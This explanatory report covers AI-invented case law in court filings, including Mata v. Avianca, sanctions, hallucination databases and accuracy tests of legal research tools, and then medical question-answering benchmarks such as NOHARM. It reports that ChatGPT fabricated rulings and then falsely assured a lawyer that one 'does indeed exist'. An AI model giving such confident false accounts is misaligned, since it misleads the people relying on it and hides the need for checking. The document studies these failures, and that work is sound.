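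1. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT agreed in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT invented them.
2. The firm filed his argument on March 1. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had checked the style and read none of the cases.
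3. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca passed the reply on without reading it. Schwartz read it and withdrew nothing.
4. In April, Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce nine. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation.
5. On April 25, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. The attachments included six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.
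6. On May 4, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. By his own later account, Schwartz now asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.
7. On May 25, Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

Anyone who read the attachments closely would have become suspicious. *Varghese* began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's claim that an airline had refused to let him board. Another decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent. But at a glance the decisions looked right, with the names of real judges and docket numbers from other cases.

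Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real was useless as a check because the model generated its confirmation the same way it had generated the case. Schwartz first presented ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it had misled him. Two weeks later, he said they had confirmed his suspicion that it answered without regard for the truth. He had also looked for *Varghese* elsewhere, which was the right check, but told nobody when he couldn't find it.

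Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He did not require an apology, reasoning that a compelled apology is not sincere.

Castel did not condemn Schwartz for using AI. He had raised the matter himself, without a request from Avianca, so the law required him to find bad faith, and careless research alone would not have brought this penalty. He found bad faith because LoDuca had signed without any inquiry, the explanations were false and kept changing, and Schwartz had kept quiet about his failed search. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April.

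### What the best-known count measures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. His database listed 129 that May, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 around the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The count reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026 and 2,184 on October 10. By November 23, it was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

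The entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* are court decisions, and most do not record a lawyer's punishment. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but he does not try to count every fake citation in court filings.

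Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), although headlines often attribute the whole count to lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction, since a warning is enough for inclusion. The courts had identified the AI tool in about a fifth of the lawyer entries. ChatGPT was the most common, but a product sold to lawyers appeared in 30 to 40 entries.

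The number of new cases may have peaked. Charlotin has logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the cases were decided before 2026, over 200 more than he had found around the end of 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way. Judges also rule weeks or months after a filing, so a fall in decisions is weak evidence about the newest filings.

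No one can turn the count of 2,334 cases into an error rate without knowing how many filings people wrote with AI. It would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, or 0.02% of ten million. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County, California, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

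The count of errors is incomplete too. An invented ruling enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. More entries could therefore mean that models invent more rulings, that more people use them, or that judges have become more watchful.

### How invented rulings still reach the courts

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent rulings in a housing dispute. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited rulings did not exist. The client had researched them with AI tools, and his solicitor, who would normally be expected to check a client's research, had relied on it without doing so. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that worse cases could lead to contempt proceedings or referral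 to the police. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed British cases (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Lawyers who pay for a specialised tool must still check its output. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer before the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

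Some people rely on a model without meaning to. In 2026, a senior British prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report in the *Guardian*, which understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search. A rule against using chatbots for research might not have prevented this. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

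A filing can still misstate the law after its invented cases are removed. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake rulings from a filing but kept the statements of law those rulings had supposedly supported. The federal court called this a cover-up. The case cost $110,204, the largest sum in any American lawyer entry in Vaquill's analysis, which counts awards of legal fees as well as fines. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in November 2026 a Delaware court dealt with a lawyer who had removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotes but kept the false claims about the law. An ordinary citation check would have passed the edited version because it no longer contained any quotations.

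Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. These errors are potentially the most damaging because lawyers and other judges treat published orders as reliable.

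Invented cases are also hard to remove once they are in the record. In *Mata*, the lawyers' own counsel accidentally listed three of the fakes as authorities in a brief about the sanctions, but noticed in time to correct it. Westlaw and LexisNexis have had to decide how to display hallucinated rulings that appear in real decisions, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

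### Whether penalties deter

Judges have generally punished concealment more severely than the original mistake. A Colorado lawyer noticed fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended in 2023 for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

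This gives lawyers a good reason to own up, but a weaker one to check in the first place. Vaquill found a median fine of $3,000 among the entries for American lawyers that list a dollar amount. If skipping the check carried a 1% chance of filing an invented ruling and being caught, the expected fine would be $30 per filing, or six minutes' work at $300 an hour. Suspension, bad publicity and an angry client do far more harm than the typical fine, so they probably provide most of the deterrence.

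Some lawyers keep citing invented cases after being caught. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another made-up precedent. Scientific American reported that, according to a justice, he then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. *Mata* and its publicity clearly did not prevent this rise. But the rise does not prove that penalties fail, because lawyers' use of AI grew quickly at the same time, and nobody knows how many more fakes they would have filed without the threat of sanctions.

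### How accurate the tools are

Lawyers need to know whether a ruling exists, what it decided and whether it is still good law. Its existence is the easiest of these to check.

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues ran the first large test of general models, asking closed-book questions about real American court cases, such as who wrote an opinion and what the court decided. The models hallucinated on between 58% and 82% of legal queries on average, according to a summary by Magesh, Surani and colleagues in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Developers have long since replaced all those models.

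Magesh and colleagues, who included Dahl, then tested research assistants with retrieval, which LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling by early 2024. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The team wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones that went wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false assumption.

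The researchers graded each answer by hand, first for correctness and then for whether its sources supported it. An answer was correct if it was relevant and contained no false statement, even if it was incomplete. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is correct but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and correct but ungrounded if it has no citation.

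An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded, and as accurate only if it was both correct and grounded. Another grader independently labeled 48 answers and agreed with the final label 85% of the time.

The tests took place between March and May 2024. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, of complete answers (%) |
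|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved it by seldom giving a usable answer. It searched only a library of practice guides, not court decisions. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to contain an error.

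### Why retrieval did not solve the problem

Choosing the right document is harder in law than in many other fields. A question may have no single answer, or the answer may be spread across several rulings from different years. Search software mostly looks for text that resembles the question, but a ruling that matches every word can still come from the wrong state or have since been overturned by a higher court.

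Lexis+ AI answered incorrectly when asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a real, still-valid ruling that described the test. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the tool supplied a real case by someone else. The case involved a man called William Luther, whose similar name probably caused the error.

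The models also misread documents that the search had found. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. It presented one party's argument as the court's decision, and it stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a ruling of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on federal law.

In many other answers, it stated overruled law with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote its statements first, then looked for citations and suppressed any ruling that Westlaw had marked as overturned. If so, this safeguard left the overruled law in the answer and removed the citation that would have shown readers it was overruled.

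After the test, LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and clarified that its promise "is not perfection", only that every linked citation is hallucination-free. That promise still did not cover whether the cited sources support the tool's claims, which was where most of the problems were. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, then let them test it after they published a first version of their study without it.

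The 17% to 33% range comes from the spring 2024 versions of legal tools, so it is not their error rate today, though UNC Law Library cited it in 2026 as evidence that such tools do hallucinate. The questions were chosen to probe different weaknesses and were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the range is not quite an error rate for everyday work in 2024 either. However, hard questions do not account for the errors, since the tools did best on questions with false assumptions and worse on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice.

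### Newer tests

Recent models invent far fewer rulings, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had been the default for free ChatGPT users between 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

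The share of citations that were fake was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At 6.57%, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one fake if the errors were independent, and a lower chance if they cluster. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a person has more to look up. The study covers only free models, and stronger models have come out since.

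On Thai law, the best models of late 2026 almost never invent statutes, even when answering from memory. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared 33 models by looking up each section of law they cited. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations or none at all, as did two open-weight models from DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run. Several smaller models did much worse, including some trained for law. OpenThai 2.0 Legal invented 19.4% of its citations. A legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the original model.

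Statutes are an easier test than court rulings. A country has a limited number of them, and their sections are numbered in order, so a guessed section will often exist, though it may be irrelevant to the question. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 82% named a law that is not in the statute book, and 18% gave a nonexistent section of a real law.

The remaining faults of strong models are less visible. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the best models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on rulings that a court had set aside. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports the results for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit whose court records Harvey used. A brief that omits a strong argument may still have perfect citations.

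Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of real appeal briefs, written before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by older models about what a case decided, only 42 of which were right. GPT-5, run as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

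Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms, known as F1, was 55.0%. Since

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

a recall of 84.4% implies a precision of about 41%, which means that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. In ordinary filings, where errors are presumably much rarer, the proportion of false alarms would be higher. Some warnings about the original text were justified, however. The agent found mistakes that the human authors of those briefs had missed, such as "216 F.3d 659" for a case at "276 F.3d 659".

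### Trials of people working with AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) tested whether trained people do better or worse legal work with AI, which tests of the tools alone cannot show. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval), or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster and improved the quality of most of their work. Students who used o1-preview handed in work with more hallucinations than those with no AI, while those who used Vincent AI had about as many. This is good evidence for retrieval, although students in an experiment have less to lose than lawyers in court.

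A July 2026 study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues), looked at checking court papers instead of drafting them. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but someone should first check that the papers justify it. The study audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted a default judgment. Four percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, 10% should have led to a smaller one, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

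The researchers then gave people an AI assistant that cited the documents behind its answers. On requirements that involved a long search through the papers, the largest reductions compared with working alone were 62% in errors and 34% in time. These results are encouraging because the assistant cited documents the reviewers already had, so they could check an answer by opening the cited page. The audit also found many errors in official legal work done without AI.

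Neither experiment followed practising lawyers through real cases, where deadlines, fees and familiarity with the tool all affect how carefully they check.

### People without a lawyer

More people are taking cases to court on their own. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades about 11% involved a self-represented party, but the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was in disputes that start with a structured account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and foreclosures, with essentially none in patent or securities cases, which demand sustained expertise.

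Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. Both studies use federal court records, so neither independently confirms the other. They also do not prove that chatbots caused the rise. Everyone gained access at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, as Shah and Levy acknowledge.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that nobody had validated the detector on legal writing and that such tools tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers. But in the study, the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly answers the objection. The Stanford researchers had trouble getting the same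 company's detector to recognise AI in court filings at all without tuning, so the true share for early 2026 could well be higher than 18%.

The benefit to these people is less clear. Their cases did not end sooner, and the pattern of outcomes suggests little change in quality. If each person's chances have stayed the same while more people file, more of them must be winning or settling, and some would otherwise have had no hearing. This supports Kohane's argument for comparing the tool with what people would have without it. But courts have more work to do. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158% above the pre-AI average. The other side must also respond to the motions in these cases, and may be paying a lawyer to do it.

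Self-represented litigants were citing invented authorities before Castel punished anyone for it. In May 2023, an Australian appeal court dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious rulings, but did not penalise him. The following month, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees, according to Charlotin's records. Losing a claim to a home or a job can be far worse than a lawyer's $3,000 fine.

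They can do only some of the checking that a lawyer can. Nadia Hicks matches each error with what would catch it:

- Fake rulings: a free lookup on CourtListener, the Free Law Project's website, which can match a citation against more than 18 million.
- Misdescribed rulings: a careful reading of the case.
- Overturned rulings: a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. The established ones require a paid subscription, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.
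- Weak or missing arguments: a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

A person without a lawyer can rule out invented rulings for free, but has little protection from the last two errors. A chatbot may also fail to correct a mistaken belief about the law that a lawyer would catch at the first meeting. In a trial question before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool did not correct the mistake.

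Conversations with a lawyer are also normally privileged, which means that an opponent cannot demand to see them. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Other courts may decide differently, but anyone who tells a chatbot the weak points of their case risks having to hand that conversation to their opponent.

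In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton's Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explain hallucinations and the possible penalties in their guides for self-represented litigants, which mention neither, and tell people how to look up a ruling. Courts could also screen citations when a document arrives, before an opponent has paid someone to find the fakes, and governments could make all rulings free to read. The nonprofit database CanLII already provides free access to most Canadian rulings, so a Canadian judge can reasonably expect anyone to check that a case exists.

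They also want AI companies to verify citations automatically in free products, or to send legal questions to a stronger model. Companies might do so sooner if courts held them liable. In 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that this amounted to practising law without a licence. Nippon Life was her opponent and had to pay lawyers to answer her filings.

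Such suits could make developers share the responsibility that professional rules put on whoever signs a filing. Self-represented litigants sign too, but they usually lack the training to check what they sign. Sharing the responsibility would put some of it on the party most able to reduce errors, but it might also lead developers to refuse legal questions altogether, which would hurt people without lawyers the most. Liability limited to invented rulings would be easier to defend, since a company can check whether a ruling exists but cannot guarantee that an argument will win.

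### Measuring what duty and penalties achieve

A random audit would give the missing error rate. Researchers could draw filings from several courts, look up every citation, and report lawyers and self-represented litigants separately. They would need filings from before 2022 as a baseline, because people also made citation errors then. If one brief in 500 contained an invented ruling, an audit of 10,000 briefs would find about 20. The true rate would then probably lie between roughly one in 820 and one in 320, which is precise enough to show whether invented rulings are rare or common.

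Researchers could test whether rules and penalties work by comparing courts that introduced them at different times. UNC Law Library notes that one state's new court rules require filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", while the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule on AI and decided against it. If AI use grew at a similar rate in both kinds of court, but invented rulings fell faster where lawyers had to certify their citations, the rule would account for some of the difference. Researchers cannot use Charlotin's database for this comparison, because courts that look harder for invented rulings will report more of them.

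The tools also need retesting. Researchers could ask the current versions new questions of the types Magesh and colleagues used, in case developers have trained on the old ones, and grade whether each ruling exists, is still good law and supports the claim. A trial could then assign practising lawyers to work on real matters with or without a tool, and have other lawyers review the filings without knowing which were prepared with one. For people without a lawyer, a court's self-help centre could offer some visitors a chatbot with a citation checker and others its usual help, then compare how their cases end.

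## Biomedical question answering, from exam scores to advice for doctors

Language models passed medical licensing exams years ago, and the best now get nearly every question right. These scores show that a model can recall medical knowledge and apply it to a neatly described case, but they are weaker evidence that its advice for a real patient would be safe. Safe advice has to be complete, and a question with one right answer can't test completeness. Researchers graded models' plans for real consultation cases in 2026 and found that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In Kenyan clinics, a tool built on a language model improved clinicians' decisions, but a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients found no significant difference in how the patients fared.

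### Four kinds of test

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from a research abstract. The model reads a paper's title, which is a question, and the abstract without its conclusion, then answers yes, no or maybe. One question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. According to the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, and the correct answer is yes.

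That answer gives the study's conclusion, which may not be what doctors now believe. In 2016, a randomised trial of about 1,900 heart-surgery patients found that a statin did not prevent atrial fibrillation. A model that answers "yes" correctly reports the older abstract's conclusion, but a patient who acted on the answer could be taking the drug without benefit.

BioASQ, a yearly competition, also tests search. Systems find relevant papers, then use them to answer questions that call for a yes or no, a single fact, a list or a summary. One yes/no question, quoted in *MedCite* (2025), is whether medical hydrology is the same as spa, and the answer is yes. The competition has since added tasks such as summarising several documents, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025).

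*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) describes MedQA as a set of 12,723 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a pregnant woman who feels a burning pain when she urinates, and the model must choose the best of several antibiotics, in this case nitrofurantoin. The question supplies the relevant facts, and the model doesn't have to decide what else to tell the woman.

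HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades free-text replies in 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by a language model. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate scoring rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

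Unlike an exam question, a rubric can penalise a reply for what it leaves out. Suppose someone writes that a neighbour is lying unconscious but breathing. A rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance at once and 5 for explaining how to keep the airway open, and take away 8 for suggesting that they wait. A reply that meets only the first criterion would earn 10 of 15 possible points, or 67%.

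### How the scores rose

Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted for medicine, scored 67.2% on MedQA in late 2022, above the pass mark of about 60%. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on licensing-exam material without any special medical training. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA that spring. Scores have since come close to the maximum, so the test can barely distinguish the leading models.

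Scores on PubMedQA have also risen. In 2019 the best model scored 68.1%, and a person working without the abstract's conclusion scored 78.0%. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that CURE, a system that combines several models, scores 95.0%.

Models had more room to improve on HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than their average. The worst case matters because a patient gets only one answer. The models were least dependable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

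Cases that unfold in stages are also harder than exam questions. In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 general models 29 standard cases piece by piece. The models often failed to list the range of conditions that could explain the symptoms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). Doctors need that list early because it determines which tests they order.

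Exam questions are also a poor sample of what people ask. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a finding that fewer than 0.7% of the questions in medical benchmarks concern suicide or self-harm. They also had a small model, Ministral-14B, answer exam questions, and asked five language models to rate the answers for several kinds of harm. The raters flagged 13.4% of the MedQA answers as critical, compared with 2.9% of the PubMedQA answers. No doctor checked these ratings, and Ministral-14B was one of the five models rating its own answers, so the percentages are a weak guide to actual danger.

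### Disturbing the questions

A model can get an exam question right by recognising a familiar pattern. To test for this, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the only correct choice for 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* (2025). A model that understands the case should choose the new option.

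Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* (2025) reports 6 wrong answers for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Llama. These are probably additional errors, not totals, because 26 out of 68 is 38%, the largest fall in accuracy that other researchers quote from this study. Part of the fall could come from the format, since people may also find "none of the other answers" harder. DeepSeek's small drop in accuracy also suggests that pattern matching can't explain every high score.

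Some models score well on exam questions about medical images even without being given the images. The wording of the questions evidently reveals much of the answer, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

Planting a false detail in the question is a harsher test. In 2025, Omar, Sorin, Collins and several co-authors wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The team counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

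The six models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A one-line caution in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, did not help significantly.

Few real patients will mention a test that doesn't exist, so those rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary answers are wrong. But patients misremember the names of tests, and doctors copy old errors from one note to the next. In a 2026 follow-up study, Omar and colleagues put false advice into hospital discharge notes. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, models could repeat this advice as though it were standard care, and the style of a claim influenced them more than its accuracy.

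### An invented disease

A tool that searched for "serum neurostatin" before the study appeared would probably have found nothing, and could have told the user so. Searching helps less when the false information is already online. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened the skin around them. They described it in a blog post in March and in two preprints in April and May.

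The team made the fraud easy to spot. The name of the supposed eye disease ended in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry. The lead author's listed university and its city did not exist. One paper included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and another passage listed the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder.

Chatbots nevertheless presented the fake disease, bixonimania, as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that blue light causes it. By 2026, chatbots were suggesting the diagnosis to people who described the symptoms. Several stopped after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, but the correction may apply only to this well-known fake disease.

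Catching this error required judging whether the source was trustworthy. Checking whether it supported the claim would not have been enough, because the papers did contain what the chatbots reported. People also failed to make that judgment. The journal *Cureus* published a paper by three authors that cited one of the bixonimania preprints, then retracted the paper in March 2026.

### Scoring the harm in a plan

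None of these tests measures how much damage an error could do. Allaf and Ozcan point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) that an ordinary hallucination rate counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally. A clinician who acted on the protocol could injure a patient.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, the most thorough attempt to weigh errors. (David Wu, who leads it, is not the Kevin Wu who built SourceCheckup.) The figures here come from the revised version of mid-2026. NOHARM's cases are electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the patient's record. Unlike most exam questions, these messages leave out facts and include irrelevant ones.

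The team built the benchmark in five steps:

1. Physicians searched 4,356 consultations from Stanford's health system and picked 149 candidates. They changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.
2. Specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields, from allergy to lung disease. In 61% of cases they adjusted the recommendations or added missing facts.
3. For each case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. This produced 1,000 variants of the 100 cases.
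4. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case. After merging duplicates and checking by hand, the team had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug.
5. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action independently, which gave 12,747 ratings.

They used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines the benefit of an action with the harm of getting it wrong:

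| Rating | What the plan should do | Error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Include the action | Omission | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Include the action | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Include the action | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Either | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Leave the action out | Commission | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Leave the action out | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Leave the action out | Commission | Severe | 24 |

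An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Their ratings of actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

In the earlier example of a urinary infection, an exam answer only has to name the antibiotic. In NOHARM's simplified version of such a case, the answer should also include a urine test and advice on when to come back, and recommending opioids or a needless scan counts as an error.

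The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as in the test of legal citations. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision is the weighted share of the plan's actions that are appropriate. Suppose a case calls for one action of weight 24, one of weight 8 and two of weight 1. A plan includes all but the first, plus one mildly inappropriate action of weight 1. Its recall is 10/34, or 29%, although it includes three of the four appropriate actions. Its precision is 10/11, or 91%, and its F1 is 44%.

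Two Gemini models grade each plan by matching it to the list of actions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.80 with physicians, and physicians scored 0.78 with one another.

### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. If a doctor followed a system's advice exactly and did nothing else, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, depending on the system. When a plan recommended nothing, 37% of cases did. Compared with recommending nothing, the weakest system reduced the rate of potential severe harm by about a third, and the strongest by more than nine-tenths.

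Doing nothing is an easy standard to beat. The doctor who wrote to the specialist would have done something while waiting for a reply, so a better comparison is what such doctors would do without help.

Omissions accounted for over 80% of the severe errors, but models also recommend dangerous things. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her cancer doctor. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs.

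All the systems did worse on the variants, although the changed details should have made no difference. The clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' did, and as a group the clinical tools scored higher overall. Asking for a complete plan improved the general models' scores, so they had left some things out because they hadn't been told how much to cover. The same request lowered the clinical tools' scores, perhaps because their makers had already given them detailed instructions.

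AMBOSS says its tool had the 2.9% rate, the lowest of any system, and Doximity says its own came first overall for safety. Both vendors may be right about the measure they chose, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools. The tools' lead over general models is also unsettled, because a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues reports that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

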